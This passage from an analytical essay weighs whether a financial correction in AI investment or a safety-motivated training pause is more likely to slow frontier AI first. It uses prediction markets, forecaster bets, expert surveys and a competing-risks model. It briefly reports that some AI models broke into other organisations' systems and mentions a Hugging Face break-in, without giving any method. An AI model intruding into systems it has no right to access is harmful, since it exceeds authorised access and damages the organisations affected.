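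Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Neither a crash nor a law can withdraw a model that people have already copied, so capabilities can't fall below the level of those models.

A financial crash might help China more than a pause would. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that Chinese AI has more varied funding, including state money, and focuses on cheap models with practical uses. After a crash, American companies might lay off staff, raise their prices and turn to defence contracts. Chinese companies could then win customers in developing countries, as they did with mobile phones and solar power, and their systems could become the standard in much of the world.

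That account is plausible about who would sell AI after a crash, but less so about who would build the best models, because Chinese developers would still be short of advanced chips and would have fewer new American models to follow. Chatham House also assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, but they kept improving steadily through 2026. China also proved less sheltered than the article suggested, since its AI shares fell before American ones that autumn.

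Surplus compute would give China a more direct route to the frontier. Chinese companies already rent some of their computing power abroad, and after a crash, neoclouds desperate to fill unused capacity would rent it out cheaply. The US government may soon block these rentals. If it doesn't, a crash could narrow the American lead in capability as well as in customers.

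## What do forecasters say, and how can the two chances be compared?

Forecasters have published numerical forecasts for AI share prices, training pauses and government restrictions, but very few for cuts in AI spending. Nobody appears to have published a forecast that compares financial pressure with safety pressure. In 2026 traders underestimated the chance of safety pauses and probably also the risk to AI shares, though some of their errors look worse than they were because the questions were loosely worded.

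Most of the forecasts come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 6 cents implies a chance of about 6%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities instead of trading.

### Did traders see the fall in share prices coming?

On 10 October, four days after the S&P 500's record, Polymarket traders saw a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). In May they had put it at about 24%. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by* and Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by* set out the terms. At least three events had to happen within 90 days of the contract's timeframe, from a list that included these:

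- Nvidia closes 50% below its record.
- SOXX, a fund of chip shares, closes 40% below its record.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro closes 50% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, stays at $1 or less for five days.

Half of these events are falls in share prices, so the contract mostly tests for the first stage of a financial correction and could pay out while spending on chips was still rising. Two of the conditions soon came within reach. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) reported that Nvidia closed 47.5% below its record on 20 November and that the main chip index was down 45% by 1 December, so SOXX had probably passed its threshold. A near miss doesn't prove that 6% was wrong, but traders had been much less worried at the top of the market than in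 the spring.

Other contracts depend on journalists' choice of words. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026* pays out if seven giant technology companies lose at least 20% over three months, or if the Nasdaq-100 index loses 15% and major financial media call it an AI bubble bursting or something similar. The broader Nasdaq index had come close to a 20% fall by early December, and a Wall Street Journal columnist had written that a "mini-bubble" had burst. Traders could dispute whether that meets the second condition.

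Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028* also requires three major outlets to use such words. In addition, either three AI stocks must stay 30% below their peaks for three months, or AI venture funding and valuations must fall for two quarters. The funding condition is closer to the second rung, but venture capital pays for only a small part of the data centres. One trader worried that something like the DeepSeek scare of January 2025 could trigger a payout just because newspapers called it a burst bubble.

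Forecasts about Nvidia itself proved inaccurate. On 6 October, Polymarket traders gave it an 89% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company, but by mid-November they gave it only 11%, according to Protos' *Jensen Huang’s exit caps a year of wrecked Nvidia predictions* (2026). Most analysts lowered their price targets only after the shares had fallen, and the broker Baird cut its target from $500 to $200 in one step. However, few people could have foreseen Huang's resignation.

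Some calmer forecasts were right. In late 2025, Metaculus users answering a question by Dumbledores_Army (2024) gave a 3% chance that a bubble in the biggest US technology shares would pop before 2026, and it didn't. On 4 November 2026, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave about a 2% chance of a valuation below $1.25 trillion. Two weeks later, Anthropic priced its shares at a level that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees.

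People who warn of crashes have a poor record too. Researchers at Cambridge University and London Business School used language models to read 795,964 articles from 170 years of *The Economist*. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but collapses followed only about 5.7% of the time. Unusually intense warnings were still informative, because the Nasdaq tended to do worse than the S&P 500 over the one to two years after them. The researchers put the chance that US shares were in a bubble at the end of September 2026 at up to 97%.

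### Has anyone forecast a cut in spending?

Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who opposes the industry, is one of the few people to have forecast an investment contraction. He predicted a large reduction in AI investment and a matching crash in AI shares by August 2029, both lasting at least three months. His forecast covers the first two rungs of the ladder together.

Ellen started at 80% or more in 2024, rose to 90% and then returned to 80%. His later revisions were larger:

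| New forecast | His reasons |
|---|---|
| 40% | Technology leaders had gained influence over the US government much faster than he expected after Trump's election |
| 50% | Microsoft had cancelled data-centre deals, AI developers were losing money, and DeepSeek was turning models into a commodity |
| 60% | He had overreacted by going down to 40%, OpenAI had failed to build a worthy GPT-5, and a recession looked possible |
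| 70% | He had spent two hours listing and weighing the arguments on both sides |

Some of these reasons no longer apply, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Microsoft later planned about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026. Others have become stronger. OpenAI's loss of about $5 billion in 2024 worried Ellen, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company was losing twice that every three months. His forecast covers almost three more years.

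His 70% works out to a little under 25% a year if spread evenly over the time remaining. His lowest forecast implies about 10% a year and his highest about 37%. His own forecasts covered that whole range in roughly a year, which gives some idea of how uncertain any such number is.

In 2025 Ellen also bet on a crash by the end of 2026 with Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster. As Remmelt and Marcus explain in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen pays $5,000 if there is no crash and receives $25,000 if there is, so he breaks even at a chance of one in six. A crash means that at least two of these things happen:

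- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Abramovitch put Ellen's chance of winning the bet at about 4%, mostly to allow for unlikely events such as fraud at one of the companies. Ellen first put it at one in four, then lowered it to one in eight, which meant he expected to lose $1,250 on average. He has effectively lost, because both AI developers earned many times the bet's thresholds in both years.

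The result is poor evidence against Ellen's own theory, because the bet tests for a demand shortfall so severe that most customers leave. Ellen thought it more likely that investors would pull out while most customers kept paying. He had suggested measures of investment, such as venture funding, but Abramovitch objected that these could change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as interest rates or tariffs.

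Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has argued that AI shares could crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers' income doesn't rise and fall with the economy. One reader replied that a crash could slow AI far more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet, because AI progress depends heavily on growing investment. Apple, by contrast, had over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good use for it, so an investor panic would hardly have slowed the iPhone.

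Todd agreed that AI would slow a lot if spending on compute fell and stayed down. He admitted that his original argument had weakened, since companies now borrow more and spend a larger share of their revenue on data centres. But he said a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and further advances might have attracted new money by then. This persuaded the reader that falling investment and slowing progress were less likely to feed each other.

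Todd's reply is convincing for a short slump. In a long one, the orders already placed would run out, and any recovery would depend on models good enough to impress investors while money was scarce.

### How well did forecasters judge safety pauses?

One Metaculus question was whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A pause of any length would count. On Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, the chance fell from 12% to 4% as users placed more bets. None of the three companies announced such a pause in 2025.

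In 2026 traders thought a safety pause at a major AI company was unlikely, but one happened. A Kalshi contract pays out if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027, with the New York Times as the source. This is the loosest form of the third rung of the safety ladder. In June the price was 13% in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* and 10% in ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027*. Two months later OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, which fits the contract's wording.

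The traders' misjudgment is partly understandable. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes the August pause as something AI companies "almost never" do. She also points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. But people had traded only about $5,000 in total on this market, so nobody had much reason to correct a bad price.

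A broader contract, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, stood at 25% in May with only three traders. A delayed product release counts, so the second rung is enough, but the company must be worth more than $100 billion or have revenue above $50 billion. Meta may have met those terms when it held back a Muse model for safety and security reasons.

By autumn, traders thought a pause was much more likely. On 10 October they put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a delay to a run that was due to start in November, but postponing a run that hasn't begun may not count as pausing training.

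### When might governments step in?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on past questions). In May and June 2026, it asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

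Such an order would belong on the fourth rung because the company couldn't lift it, but it might not slow research at all. The experts' 25% works out to 11% a year if "by 2028" means the end of that year, or 17% if it means the beginning.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Although the order cut off many of a frontier model's users, it wouldn't count as a restriction in the survey because Anthropic had already released both models.

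Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers and thought Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos showed models had become dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary. They also noted that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can publish it. The summer's events fit both views, since the companies restrained themselves but their models still broke into other organisations' systems.

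People who want a slowdown tend to publish plans rather than odds. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause, but if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, they would end it and resume development as slowly as they could without losing. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) urges people to lobby AI companies or the California government for a pause within 6 to 12 months. He recommends lobbying the federal government for one only if an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face break-in occurs within six months, which suggests he sees little hope of a federal pause otherwise.

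### What do forecasts of AI progress assume?

Jurkovic's median estimate is that AI could reach superintelligence by early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions". Because the estimate assumes no slowdown, it can't be used to judge how likely a safety slowdown is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected much slower progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their April and May 2026 forecasts of the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. The median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Together, these medians imply that the horizon would take two and a half to three years to double after 2026.

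That would be a severe capability slowdown, the third rung of the financial ladder. But the experts may not have noticed this implication, because they answered two separate questions and the two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark in 2028. Neither group's median shows what would cause the slowdown.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, expects compute to keep growing until 2030 and gives three credible reasons the trend might break. The first is a change in how society coordinates AI development, for example through investor sentiment or tight regulation. The second is a shortage of chips or energy. The third is a fundamental change, such as AI doing much of the research, which could speed progress up. Epoch AI groups financial and safety pressure together and doesn't say which is more likely, but its compute forecast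 explicitly depends on investment continuing to grow.

To compare the pressures properly, we would also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an investment contraction if governments ordered a pause. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well these systems handle conditional ones. He also complains that prediction markets constantly game their resolution criteria.

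### Which would come first?

Statisticians call this a competing-risks problem, in which several events are possible but only one can come first. Suppose an investment contraction has a 25% chance of happening each year, a binding safety slowdown has a 15% chance, and the two are independent. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the yearly rates implied by Ellen's 70% and the experts' forecast of a restricted release.

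The chance of getting through a year with neither event is 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%. For two years it is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41%. That leaves 59% to divide between finance and safety. Because both could happen in the same year, the division should use their continuous rates instead of their yearly chances. A yearly chance p corresponds to a rate of

h = −ln(1 − p)

which gives 0.288 for finance and 0.163 for safety. The chance that finance comes first within t years is

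h(finance) / [h(finance) + h(safety)] × (1 − e^(−[h(finance) + h(safety)] × t))

A financial correction accounts for 64% of the combined rate, so over two years it happens first in about 38% of cases. A safety-motivated slowdown happens first in about 21%, and neither happens in about 41%. The table shows how other assumptions change these figures.

| Assumption | Finance first | Safety first | Both at once | Neither |
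|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 38% | 21% | – | 41% |
| A shared shock, with a 12% chance each year, starts both | 24% | 5% | 19% | 52% |
| Any safety-motivated training pause counts (80% a year) | 15% | 83% | – | 2% |
| Any price correction in AI shares counts (60% a year) | 75% | 13% | – | 12% |
| An event counts only when models slow, which takes 18 months longer for finance | 10% | 27% | – | 63% |

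In the shared-shock row, each event still has the same total chance per year, but some of that chance now comes from a cause that triggers both. The events therefore coincide more often, which makes two years with neither more likely. If ties count for safety, on the grounds that a pause takes effect sooner, the two sides are equal at 24%.

Shared shocks are probably less frequent than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, they see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together these forecasts imply about a 16% chance by 2031, or roughly 3% a year. With a 3% annual chance of a shared shock, both slowdowns start at once in only 4% of cases, and a financial correction stays well ahead of a safety-motivated slowdown, at 35% to 18%. Smaller incidents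 could also frighten both regulators and investors, so the right annual figure may be somewhat higher than 3%.

A safety-motivated slowdown could also cause a financial one. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that "a pause probably equals an AI winter". In this view, investment depends on momentum, and if a pause broke it, only steadily improving chips would keep AI advancing. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and didn't have this effect, but an indefinite one might. Safety concerns would then be the initial cause, but much of the delay that followed would be financial.

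The ranking depends more on definitions than on anything else in the table. The 80% figure for training pauses is also invented, but a low figure is hard to defend after a year in which both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training. If every pause or every share-price correction counts, either side could easily claim to be right, even though AI might not have slowed in either case.

The last row matters because investment contractions take so long to affect frontier models. To slow progress within two years, a contraction would have to begin in the first six months. In this row, a safety slowdown is assumed to take effect immediately, which is right for a halt in training but too early for a capability ceiling that no model has reached yet.

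Ranking the two by which comes first also ignores how much time each would take away from development. In the original example, an investment contraction has a 44% chance of happening at all within two years, and a safety slowdown has a 28% chance. Suppose a contraction delays the best models by eight months, and a safety slowdown, in the form of a compulsory wait between generations, delays them by three and a half months. Both figures are within the ranges estimated earlier. The expected delay is then about 3.5 months from a contraction and about one month from a safety slowdown.

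A safety-motivated slowdown is less likely than a financial correction, so it would have to cause a delay about 1.6 times as long to have the same expected effect. A compulsory wait would cause far too short a delay. A long American ceiling that delayed the world's best model by 14 months would cause just enough, an average of 3.9 months after accounting for the chance that it never happens. But that assumes it is as likely as the milder measure, and a ceiling that strict is surely less likely.
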